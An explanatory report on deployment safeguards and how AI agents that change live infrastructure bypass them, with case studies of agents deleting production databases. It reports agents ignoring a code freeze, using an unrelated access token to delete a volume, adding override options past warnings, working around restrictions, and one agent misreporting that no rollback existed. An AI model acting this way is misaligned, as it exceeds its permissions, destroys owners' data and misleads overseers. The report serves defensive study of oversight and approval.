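# Which deployment safeguards still work when an AI agent changes infrastructure as it goes

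## How planned releases are made safe, and what an improvising agent changes

Release engineering is the practice of moving software and configuration changes safely and repeatably from a repository, which stores a team's code and its edit history, into live systems. It matters because changes are the usual cause of incidents. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on reliable operations, attributes a majority of the company's incidents to pushes of new programs or configuration.

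AI agents now make some of these changes. An agent is a language model with tools for reading logs, querying monitoring systems and running commands. Some agents write code that goes through the ordinary release process. Others repair live systems directly, composing each command from the output of the previous one, so much of the release process cannot be applied to their changes.

### One release, step by step

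In a 2020 article, Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), described how the company usually releases changes. An automated series of steps, called a pipeline, carries a change from the repository to production, the live system that customers use. AWS (2021) reprinted the article in a submission to NIST, the US standards agency.

A planned release starts with code review. A colleague must approve the change before it joins the main branch of the code, and the pipeline blocks any unreviewed commit. Reviewers look for mistakes and judge whether the change is safe to deploy. A sample checklist asks whether existing monitoring will cover it, whether everything it depends on is already live, and whether the team can roll it back. After the review, no engineer needs to look at the change again, and Liguori writes that she usually forgets about it and starts her next task.

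The pipeline then compiles the code and runs unit tests, which check small pieces of the program against simulated versions of everything outside it. It produces a signed package with a checksum, so that every machine receives the same code. That package next goes to staging environments. The one Amazon calls gamma copies production as closely as possible, including its alarms and deployment settings, and the tests there call real interfaces on real infrastructure.

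In production, the pipeline first deploys a change to a single machine or container, the "one box", which typically serves at most ten percent of a region's requests. This is an example of a canary, the small part of a service that receives a change first so that engineers can compare it with the unchanged part, the control. The pipeline monitors error rates and response times on the one box separately, because a fault there may be too small to show in the figures for the whole service. If they worsen, the pipeline restores the previous version and stops the rollout.

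Otherwise the pipeline spreads the change slowly, typically replacing no more than a third of the machines in a region at a time. It starts with a region that has little traffic, moves to a busy one where customers are likely to exercise all the new code, and then deploys to several regions at once. It waits at least one hour after each one-box stage, at least twelve hours after the first region, and at least two to four hours after each later group. A stage can also require a minimum number of requests, such as 100 calls to a particular function, so that a change doesn't pass just because few people used it. If a serious alarm goes off during any of these waits, the pipeline restores the previous version. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

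Configuration, infrastructure templates and operating-system patches go through the same kind of pipeline as code, since a bad setting can hurt customers as much as bad code. Urgent fixes go through the same steps with shorter waits, after very senior engineers scrutinize them. When an alarm is active, the pipeline blocks new deployments by default because another change could prolong the outage, so a developer has to override the block to deploy a fix.

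### What the four assumptions buy

These safeguards assume that someone planned the change in advance, that someone else reviewed it, that it will be repeated identically across a fleet of machines, and that it can be applied to a few of them first.

When a team plans a change in advance, it can make sure the change can be safely undone. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by Sandeep Pokkunuri of Amazon, describes two servers that send each other a heartbeat every five seconds to show that they are running. An engineer changes the interval to ten seconds. Although this changes only one number, it is unsafe both to deploy and to roll back. During the rollout, servers on the old version receive nothing for more than five seconds, treat their partners as dead and close the connections. A team that knows about the change in advance can first make every server accept a ten-second gap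 and then, usually some days later, slow the heartbeat. It can also test the rollout and rollback beforehand. Amazon's engineers install a new version on about half of a test fleet, then on all of it, then return to the old one, and they pass the change only if no stage produces errors.

Review provides a second judgement on the exact text that will run. A test suite checks only what somebody thought to test, while a reviewer can ask why the change exists or notice that it depends on something that isn't live yet.

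If a release repeats the same change on similar servers, a fault on the first server is evidence that the rest may fail too, and the servers without the change show what would have happened anyway. Without that control, engineers can only compare the system before and after the change. Google's engineers call that comparison risky because time is one of the biggest sources of variation in the measurements. For example, the figures after a Monday release will differ from the weekend's regardless of what the release did.

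Trying the change on a few machines first, called a canary, limits the blast radius, or how much of a system or how many users a bad change can harm. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20 percent of the requests it handles, so if it receives 5 percent of the traffic, only 1 percent of all requests fail. This calculation holds only to the extent that the canary is separate from the rest of the system, and the separation is rarely perfect. The canary may share a database or network with the control, the machines without the change. A bad canary can then harm the control too, which makes the difference between them harder to detect.

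Even with a good staging environment, a canary is still needed because, as Google's engineers point out, test environments never match production completely. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that any check before deployment, even a mathematical proof, tests a program against a model of its surroundings, and that no reasoning inside the model can establish that it left nothing out. For software that agents write, they therefore recommend a familiar sequence: replayed traffic, a shadow copy whose answers users never see, a small canary, then gradual release with a tested rollback.

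### An agent that decides as it goes

An improvising agent is an AI agent that decides which commands to run as it works, instead of following a plan written beforehand. It bases each decision on what it has observed so far, including the results of earlier commands.

Microsoft illustrates the loop with a sample incident for Azure SRE Agent, a product that diagnoses and repairs systems in Microsoft's cloud. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large services running.) After an alert about high memory use, the agent checks the measurements and finds that memory has climbed to 94 percent over two hours. It looks for recent deployments, finds none, and retrieves a record of an earlier incident that a restart had resolved. It then restarts the service, asking for approval first if its settings require it, and checks again to find memory use at 42 percent.

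*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how AI Operator, an agent at Google, handles incidents. The agent applies a remedy and waits for a set period. If the incident continues, it starts a new investigation to find a different remedy.

Much of an agent's work is inspecting the system. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in live test systems, the agents ran about 19 to 28 read commands before first attempting a repair. Their repairs then varied. Stratus favoured edits to the system's settings, which made up around 40 percent of its write actions, while the coding agents Claude Code and Codex favoured commands that restart the software. Microsoft presents such variability as the advantage over a script, because an agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, depending on the evidence.

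That is a good reason to use such an agent, but it also undermines the four assumptions, starting with the one about the plan. The agent chooses each command only after reading the output of the last one, so engineers can't rehearse the command, split it into two safe steps or prepare a way to undo it. Reviewers also have no finished plan to read, and can at best approve commands one at a time as they come up. Microsoft offers a review mode that works this way and recommends it for production incidents, but its incident response plans run autonomously by default.

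An improvising agent's changes often don't repeat either, because a repair tends to fit the one thing that broke. An agent makes a one-off change to a single target, with no identical change before or after it. Such a change has no control group and no second machine that can benefit from what happened on the first.

People also improvise during outages, and release engineering has mostly responded by trying to stop them. In its NIST submission, AWS advises agencies to limit people's direct access to systems as far as possible, and to put extra monitoring and time limits on the emergency access that remains. An agent with a command line has that direct access again and works faster than a person. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that its mistakes can spread far more widely and quickly than a human operator's. An agent that repairs incidents also makes changes while alarms are sounding,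 which is when an AWS pipeline would hold deployments back.

### Two routes into production

Many agents that change infrastructure never touch a live system. In *Automated Incident Remediation with AWS DevOps Agent and Kiro CLI*, Jishnu Dasgupta and Chetan Dharma of AWS connect two agents. AWS DevOps Agent investigates an incident and produces a repair plan. Kiro CLI, a coding agent, then turns the plan into an edit of the application's code or of the template that describes its infrastructure. Kiro's instructions limit it to three files and rule out deletions. Its work ends in a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit, which a developer must approve before the deployment pipeline takes over. Even if the agents improvised, the pipeline receives a fixed text that a person has read. The team can test it, stage it, try it on a canary and roll it back like any other release, so all four assumptions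 can hold.

Agents that work in delivery pipelines normally propose changes, and a human approves the merge. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, found this pattern across research prototypes and commercial products. No system they examined let an agent alter deployment policies, approval gates or rollback thresholds without human approval. They conclude that safety in these systems comes mainly from the surrounding process rather than from any guarantee about the agent itself, which means it lasts only as long as the agent's changes go through that process.

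Some agents now bypass the planned release process. AWS DevOps Agent could only read live systems until 25 August 2026, when AWS added the ability to change them. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature on two staged faults. The agent could not restore a missing firewall rule, because AWS had left that operation off its list of supported actions. It did restore a missing network route after Takayama approved the change, and the application recovered. Every such change needs an operator's approval, consistent with *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the permissions AWS publishes for the feature.

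Microsoft's agent has a wider reach and can run any Azure command-line command its permissions allow, except deletions and commands that touch the store of passwords and keys. Google's AI Operator has been used in thousands of incidents. It acts without approval in minor ones and asks a human before critical operations. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on this kind of work by giving them 19 tools for monitoring and changing a running system and invoking the agents repeatedly over a long run.

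The same AWS agent can pass its plan to Kiro and end in a pull request, or it can ask for approval and run the command itself. A release pipeline can act only on the pull request, so the product's label tells us very little about whether the pipeline's safeguards apply.

### A checkout service and three changes

A hypothetical online shop runs its checkout service on 200 identical web servers. The servers share one database, and one global routing rule determines which servers receive each customer's request. Payments begin to fail, and an improvising agent with direct access to production writes three changes while it reads the logs.

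Change A raises the limit on database connections from 10 to 20 on each of 200 web servers. The agent improvised it after seeing in the logs that requests were waiting for a free connection. Although improvised, the change is the same on every server, so the agent could easily try it on one first. That trial might not reveal much, because the servers share the database. Suppose the database accepts at most 3,000 connections. If every server uses its full allowance, the fleet needs 2,000 connections before the change and 4,000 after it. Changing one server adds only 10, so the database would run out only after more than 100 servers had been changed.

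Change B deletes a storage volume. The agent is trying to add disk space for more detailed logs and finds that the account has reached its quota, the provider's cap on total storage. To free some of the quota, it deletes a volume that looks unused because no running machine has it attached. The deletion can't be tried on a small scale first, because it affects a single volume, and it can't be undone without a backup. If an accounting job attaches that volume once a month, every measurement will look healthy until the job next runs. The Microsoft and AWS agents would both be stopped before the deletion, because both companies block deletions, and at AWS the block holds even if an operator approves the change.

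Change C edits the global routing rule to steer requests away from a group of servers that return errors. The service uses this one rule for every request, so the edit affects all customers as soon as it takes effect, and a mistake could stop every payment at once. The agent can save the old text of the rule before editing it, but may be unable to restore it if the agent's own connection to production runs through the same rule.

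## What went wrong when agents changed live systems

The best-known incidents closely resemble change B, the deletion of a volume that seemed unused. Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted three live databases and, by the Financial Times's account, an entire environment inside AWS. The owners of the three databases have described their incidents publicly. For the AWS outage, the accounts from anonymous employees and the company differ.

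### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent builds and hosts apps from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app around a database of executives and companies. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and by SaaStr's count had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The project's instruction file also required the agent to show every proposed change before making it.

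On 18 July, the ninth day of the experiment, Lemkin found that the agent had wiped the live database, which had held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. In screenshots from Lemkin cited in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent said it had run `npm run db:push` when the database appeared empty. Commands of this kind change a database's structure to match the one described in the code, and they can delete data that no longer fits.

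The agent then misinformed Lemkin about the damage, telling him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that no rollback was possible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also covers databases, and Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent also claimed to have destroyed months of work in seconds. The app was only nine days old, so the agent's claim is weak evidence of how long the deletion took. The data were real but the app was a demo, and heise online puts Lemkin's own loss at about 100 hours of work.

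### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to these sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives a full summary.

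The exact command remains unclear. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, the cloud-cost consultant Corey Quinn (2026) says it was a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, the AWS tool that builds infrastructure from templates, but he gives no source. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters that Amazon confirmed the outage and that a spokesperson called it brief and blamed user error. In its statements, Amazon did not say how long the outage lasted or mention any lost data.

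The newspaper also described a second outage, involving another Amazon tool called Q Developer. Amazon said the claim that it affected AWS was "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a provider of free data engineering courses, published an hour-by-hour timeline of his incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was moving a new website to AWS using Claude Code. To save perhaps five to ten dollars a month, he had the new site share infrastructure with his existing course platform, against the agent's advice to keep them separate.

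They were using Terraform, which records the infrastructure it has already built in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled expecting five or six new resources and seeing a plan to create a hundred. Claude Code was already creating them when he noticed the number, because he was running it in a mode that skips permission prompts.

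Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates and leave production alone. While it worked, he copied the state file from the old computer. The agent unpacked that file into the working folder, so Terraform's list now described the live course platform. The agent then proposed finishing the cleanup with `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list. Grigorev wrote in his post that the agent announced the command and he didn't stop it, but in the interview he remembered the agent suggesting it and him agreeing.

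The command ran at about 11 p.m. and deleted the database, the network, the server cluster and the load balancers. It also deleted the automatic snapshots that Grigorev was counting on. The database held two and a half years of coursework, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. Grigorev upgraded to a paid support plan, and AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and the course platform came back with its data.

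### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realizing that it also gave access to everything else.

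The agent used the token to send Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. It removed the production database and appeared to remove the volume's backups too.

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April. Some accounts date it to Saturday, 25 April, which is when Crane posted, but the post describes the previous afternoon. By Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

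Railway recovered the data, but early accounts treated the loss as lasting because Crane wrote before anything had been restored. An entry dated 27 April in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Mason Leib of ABC News (2026) reported that Crane had announced the recovery on the Sunday, and that he and Railway's chief executive both said it took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has all its data again. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups offsite.

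### Which safeguards could have worked

Nobody planned these deletions the way a team plans a release. Lemkin and Crane hadn't asked for a deletion, so a reviewer who read the task beforehand would have found nothing alarming in it. Grigorev had a sensible four-step plan for his migration, but the command that did the deleting was part of a cleanup he hadn't planned. Kiro reportedly made its own plan, and neither side's account makes clear whether anyone read that plan before it ran.

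A canary would have been useless in all four cases, because each change was made once, to a single target. Deleting a twentieth of a database first would only have shown that the delete command works. The DataTalks.Club incident came closest to a gradual rollout, since the agent had been removing duplicates one by one before it switched to `terraform destroy`. But Grigorev could not have learned anything about the new command from those earlier deletions, because the new command took its targets from a different list.

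Automatic rollback couldn't have done much for the lost databases either. An alarm would have gone off after the data was gone, and restoring a database requires a surviving copy of it, not just the previous version of the program. At AWS, the separation between regions did contain the damage, although Quinn thinks Amazon's phrase "one of our 39 Geographic Regions" plays down an outage that removed Cost Explorer from the whole mainland China partition.

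Other safeguards could have prevented each deletion or made it easy to reverse. They were ordinary ones, and most were missing or switched off.

| Case | What could have helped | Why it didn't | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | An enforced freeze; separate test and live databases | The freeze was only an instruction to the agent; Replit used one database for both purposes | Replit separated the databases and connects the agent to the test one |
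| Cost Explorer | A second engineer's approval; a narrower role | AWS didn't require approval for this change, by the newspaper's account; the engineer's role was too broad | AWS made peer review mandatory for production access |
| DataTalks.Club | A dry run; deletion protection; an independent backup | Grigorev let the agent run Terraform unchecked; he had neither of the other two | Grigorev reads every plan and runs the commands himself |
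| PocketOS | A token limited to one project; a delay before deletion | The token covered the whole account; only Railway's dashboard had the delay | Railway extended its 48-hour delay to requests sent by programs |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to do it. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Railway also had reason to know about the missing delay, because another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that `volumeDelete` works immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window covers only deletions made through the dashboard.

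Written rules failed at both Replit and PocketOS. No mechanism enforced Lemkin's freeze, unlike the block that an AWS pipeline applies during an alarm. SaaStr concluded that Replit's design at the time made a true freeze impossible. PocketOS had also given its agent explicit safety rules. Such rules may make a bad command less likely, but they can't stop one that the agent sends.

The DataTalks.Club case casts doubt on human approval as a solution. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, saw the command and let it through. He expected `terraform destroy` to remove the duplicates, and it would have done so with the state file that had been in the folder earlier, but the agent had since changed what the command would do. A dry run would have listed the production database among the things to delete, but the text of the command didn't show this.

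### Would a careless person have done the same?

Amazon argues that the AI was incidental to the Cost Explorer outage. It blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) that allowed more than it should have, and says the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts.

The Financial Times's sources give a different emphasis, saying that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same permissions. In both incidents, they say, the engineer could make changes without a second person's approval. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

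Both accounts describe permissions that were too wide, and Amazon's published reply doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The dispute is mostly about which of these facts to call the cause. The Decoder says Amazon's explanation of user error is hard to reconcile with its adding peer review only afterwards. That objection seems weak, since a company would tighten access whether the user or the agent was at fault. The new rule also covers production access in general, which fits Amazon's explanation.

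A second dispute in March 2026 concerned Amazon's retail site. Amazon said that one of several recent outages involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times had seen an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and a later version without those words. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. That denial is consistent with the peer-review rule at AWS, which followed a separate incident in another part of the company. The retail case is weaker evidence about improvising agents because the error reached the live system through a person.

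Amazon's position has considerable merit, because a person could have typed every command known from these cases. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's systems handled the agent's request exactly as they would have handled one from an automated pipeline. Grigorev blames himself, not Claude, for his incident. In each case, a limit on access could have stopped a careless employee as well as an agent.

But the other cases also suggest that an agent adds something to the human error, and speed is the obvious candidate. The agent's speed matters more before a command is sent than after. At PocketOS, a person who sent the same request would also have deleted the volume in nine seconds, but they would first have had to find the token, look up the request and copy in the volume's ID, which would have given them time to reconsider or ask a colleague. At DataTalks.Club, the agent had started building the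 unwanted resources before Grigorev could object to the plan.

Abdelwahab observes that agents also take more turns than people do, and that each turn is another chance to hit a misconfigured permission. Suppose one command in 10,000 causes an accident this way, whether a person or an agent runs it. A person who runs 50 commands a day will cause an accident about every 200 days, and an agent that runs 5,000 will cause one about every two days. Amazon could therefore be right that any tool might make the mistake, even if a company that deploys agents sees far more accidents.

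Agents may also override warnings. Prisma, which sells database tools, points out that when a warning blocks an automated command, the error message often names the option that overrides it. An agent trying to make the command succeed may add that option. The company cites a case in which a request to add one field to a database ended with 87 tables deleted, because a settings file pointed to the production database.

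The PocketOS token is the hardest thing to reconcile with Amazon's argument. Like the role at AWS, the token was misconfigured, but nobody at PocketOS knew what it could do, and Crane says the company would never have stored it if it had known. An employee with a login problem in staging would be unlikely to search unrelated files for another key and then use it to delete a volume. The excess permission did no harm until an agent looked for a way around an obstacle. In October 2026 Anthropic reported similar behaviour more generally in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had mostly worked around restrictions on real websites instead of stopping.

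Grigorev's case comes closest to a direct comparison between a person and an agent, because both had the same access. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked his production state file into that folder and then run `terraform destroy`, because he knows exactly what that does. He was judging in hindsight, and he admits to being overconfident about Terraform. Still, his account describes how delegation produced the error. Grigorev knew what the file was, and the agent had the information about where it had put it, but neither connected the two before the command ran.

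The agents' own explanations are much poorer evidence. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Crane published what he called a written confession, in which Cursor's agent listed the rules it had broken. A language model writes such explanations afterwards, when someone asks for them, and they may not describe what led to the command. Replit's agent had also just been wrong about whether a rollback existed, which was easy to check.

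Amazon is probably right that tighter permissions are the remedy, since they would protect against people and agents alike, but it is probably too quick to dismiss the agent's part in what went wrong. Loose permissions that cause little trouble when people hold them can become dangerous when an agent does, because it acts more often and may try things that the person who granted the access never considered.

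It is unknown how much more dangerous agents are than engineers working by hand. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and incident reports can't confirm or refute that. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved, but it doesn't count how many tasks agents attempted. People also rarely write about agents' successful changes, and a database that an engineer deletes by hand seldom makes the national news.

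The same selection makes it hard to judge how often recovery succeeds. All three databases described here were recovered, but in October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described a finished season that could not air after an agent wiped it. To test Amazon's claim, a company would have to count the changes made by agents and by people with the same permissions, then compare the share in each group that did damage.

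## Reviewing a change that is composed while it runs

AWS responded to the Cost Explorer outage by requiring peer review for production access. Peer review of a planned change depends on a finished text, enough time to read it, and a reviewer who knows the system well enough to notice what is wrong or missing. Even then, reviewers can miss problems that lie outside the text. In April 2022, an Atlassian script that had passed peer review deleted the sites of 775 customers.

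### The reviewed script that deleted 883 sites

Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking tool Jira and the document-sharing tool Confluence, wanted to remove an old add-on app from customers' sites because it had built the same functions into one of its own products. According to its incident review (Atlassian, 2022), the team requesting the deletion supplied the IDs of the sites instead of the app's ID for each site. The deletion interface accepted either kind of ID and did not warn whether it would delete the app or the site.

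None of the usual safeguards covered that list. The peer reviewers checked which interface the script called and how, but not what the IDs referred to. A test in staging couldn't have caught the mistake, because the IDs didn't exist there. The first production run, on 30 sites, worked because engineers had collected the IDs for those sites before the misunderstanding.

The next run began at 07:38 UTC on 5 April and deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes, about one every 1.6 seconds. The first customer complained eight minutes in. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script used a standard deletion procedure, and engineers connected the complaint to the script only at 08:53. They had also run the script in the wrong mode, permanent deletion. TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022) quotes the company's explanation that the script could either mark data for deletion,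 which is recoverable, or delete it permanently.

Some customers waited 14 days to get their sites back because Atlassian had never automated the recovery of many sites at once. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. Backups limited the data loss to about five minutes. In a later update, Atlassian said it had reduced the number of services allowed to delete sites and begun introducing delayed deletion.

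### Why an improvised sequence has no finished text

Atlassian's reviewers could at least have asked for the list of IDs, but when an agent improvises, the equivalent list doesn't exist until shortly before the command runs.

Suppose the agent reaches change B, the deletion of a storage volume, in five steps. It tries to create a volume for its logs and gets a quota error, looks up the quota, lists the existing volumes, checks which ones are attached, and deletes one that isn't. The ID in the fifth command comes from the output of the fourth, so until then a reviewer can read only the agent's intention to free some space. If the fourth step had found every volume attached, the fifth would have been a different command. If each of the first four steps has three outcomes that matter, there are 81 possible routes to the fifth.

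By the time there is a command to review, the agent is ready to run it, customers are waiting, and the reviewer hasn't read the logs that led to it. Teams can approve each command, approve a plan with limits, review rules in advance, or turn the agent's proposal into code for the normal pipeline.

### Approving each command

If every command needs approval, the reviewer sees its exact text and can stop one that is plainly destructive or unrelated to the task. But the text may not make the command's effect clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 290 reports about agents working on files, 31 of which involved uninformative prompts. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that script to run. In change B, the reviewer would see a volume's ID but not what the volume stores.

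People also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts, though most of those commands are probably safe. To test whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

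Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action. The model blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six commands that the model had allowed, so requiring approval from both the testers and the model would have stopped 943, barely more than the model alone.

Anthropic published these results while making auto mode the default. It gives no false-alarm rate for the test, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk and lacked the knowledge of the environment that makes a reviewer useful. An engineer reviewing changes to a familiar database would probably do better, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

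Careful code review doesn't seem to guarantee careful review of an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The figure was 70 percent among developers who had heard of a security incident or bad practice involving agents, and 43 percent among those who hadn't. That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, so it doesn't seem to be only a result of heavy users hearing of more incidents.

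Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve infrastructure changes and destructive commands without scrutiny. The survey can't establish that inspecting diffs made them more careful, but a diff gives a reviewer something concrete to check.

Fewer permission requests might also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 47.7 percent of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A team could let the agent read freely and have it ask only before it changes something.

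That would also save time. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took about eight seconds per approval. At that rate, approving every command in a repair with 25 read commands and five changes would take four minutes, while approving only the changes would take 40 seconds. Both figures assume that someone is already watching. Eight seconds is also far too short to find out whether a monthly job uses a volume.

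Simple programs can do some of the checking. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested fixed rules on 9,930 shell commands. The rules caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the valid ones. They catch mistakes such as bad syntax or an option that doesn't exist. They can't help with change B, because a command that deletes the wrong volume is still valid.

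### Approving a plan with limits

An agent can also finish its investigation, stop, and submit a plan of changes. At L2 on Google's scale of agent autonomy, which runs from L0 to L4, a person must approve any plan before the agent carries it out. For change C, the edit to the global routing rule, a useful plan might limit the agent to editing the checkout rule and moving traffic away from at most 20 servers. It would also require the agent to restore the rule's old text if payments haven't recovered within five minutes.

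People seem to read plans more critically than single commands. Anthropic says Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger. Still, a plan can expose a bad strategy that no single command would. A reviewer who read the plan behind change B might ask why failing payments call for more log storage.

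A reviewer can't check details that the plan leaves open. If the plan says "delete unused volumes", the agent still decides which volumes count as unused. The reviewer could approve a sensible purpose and never see the wrong ID, much as happened at Atlassian. The plan should name every target, and the agent should ask for approval again when a result no longer fits the plan. An engineer who knows the system might need five minutes to review each version, so a repair that keeps producing unexpected results could take longer to approve than to carry out.

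In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents on multi-step tasks, either checking only at the end or also at intermediate points chosen by a mathematical model. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The model minimizes the expected time spent confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work. Redoing work can't restore a deleted volume, so on live systems a person should check before every irreversible step, even where skipping the check would be faster on average.

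Approval also has to control what the agent can run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, where the agent can still act after a reviewer records a rejection. A plan that exists only in the agent's instructions is advisory, like Lemkin's code freeze on Replit. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates permission to draft a change from permission to apply it. It found fairly strong evidence for agents that diagnose problems but much less for agents that change systems, which is a good reason not to give the agent permission to apply changes.

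### Reviewing rules and intent in advance

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that people can't keep reading machine-written code line by line without tiring and rubber-stamping it. They want engineers to review designs, intent and policies instead. For live repairs, engineers would decide in advance what an agent may do and for what purpose. For example, they might let it restart a server but never delete storage.

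Such a rule adds no delay during the outage and would stop change B, whatever the agent believed about the volume. It would probably not stop change A, which raises the database connection limit on every web server. That change has a legitimate purpose and engineers routinely adjust the setting, so a rule that allows connection limits to rise would probably let it through. To stop it, the rule's author would need to think of the database's own limit beforehand.

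People may also avoid making the decisions that such rules require. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked about 60 percent of the unwanted ones, compared with about 40 percent for those who wrote standing rules. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task, and they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. Their "never" rules blocked every action they covered.

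In a third group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven unwanted actions, and people approved 46 percent of them. The tasks involved matters such as travel insurance and bank transactions, so engineers might do considerably better. But a policy that refers most actions to a person is still approval per command, and a team that wants its rules to provide protection has to include some that block actions outright.

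### Sending the proposal back through the pipeline

The agent's proposal can also become a code edit, as when AWS DevOps Agent passes its plan to Kiro. The team then again has a finished text to review, along with tests and a gradual rollout. This works well for change A if the connection limit is in the repository, and for change C if the routing rule is there. It may not work for change B, because the code may not include a forgotten volume. The team would then have to use a deletion script, and Atlassian's reviewers and staging tests both missed the wrong IDs in one.

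The pipeline is also slow. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people on open-source projects. The median time from opening to review was 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in the later ones. An on-call engineer would respond much faster, but the tests and staged rollout would still follow. If payments are failing, someone may need to make a temporary repair by hand while the permanent one goes through the pipeline.

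Reviewers' attention fades here too. In the same study, the approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in earlier reviews to 36.8 percent in later ones, and people left 22 percent fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the extra trust. The drop in comments is more consistent with habit, although reviewers might reasonably write less about better code.

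Automatic checks can't fully make up for a tired reviewer. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of an infrastructure template that passes the syntax check but fails when deployed because it names an outdated machine image.

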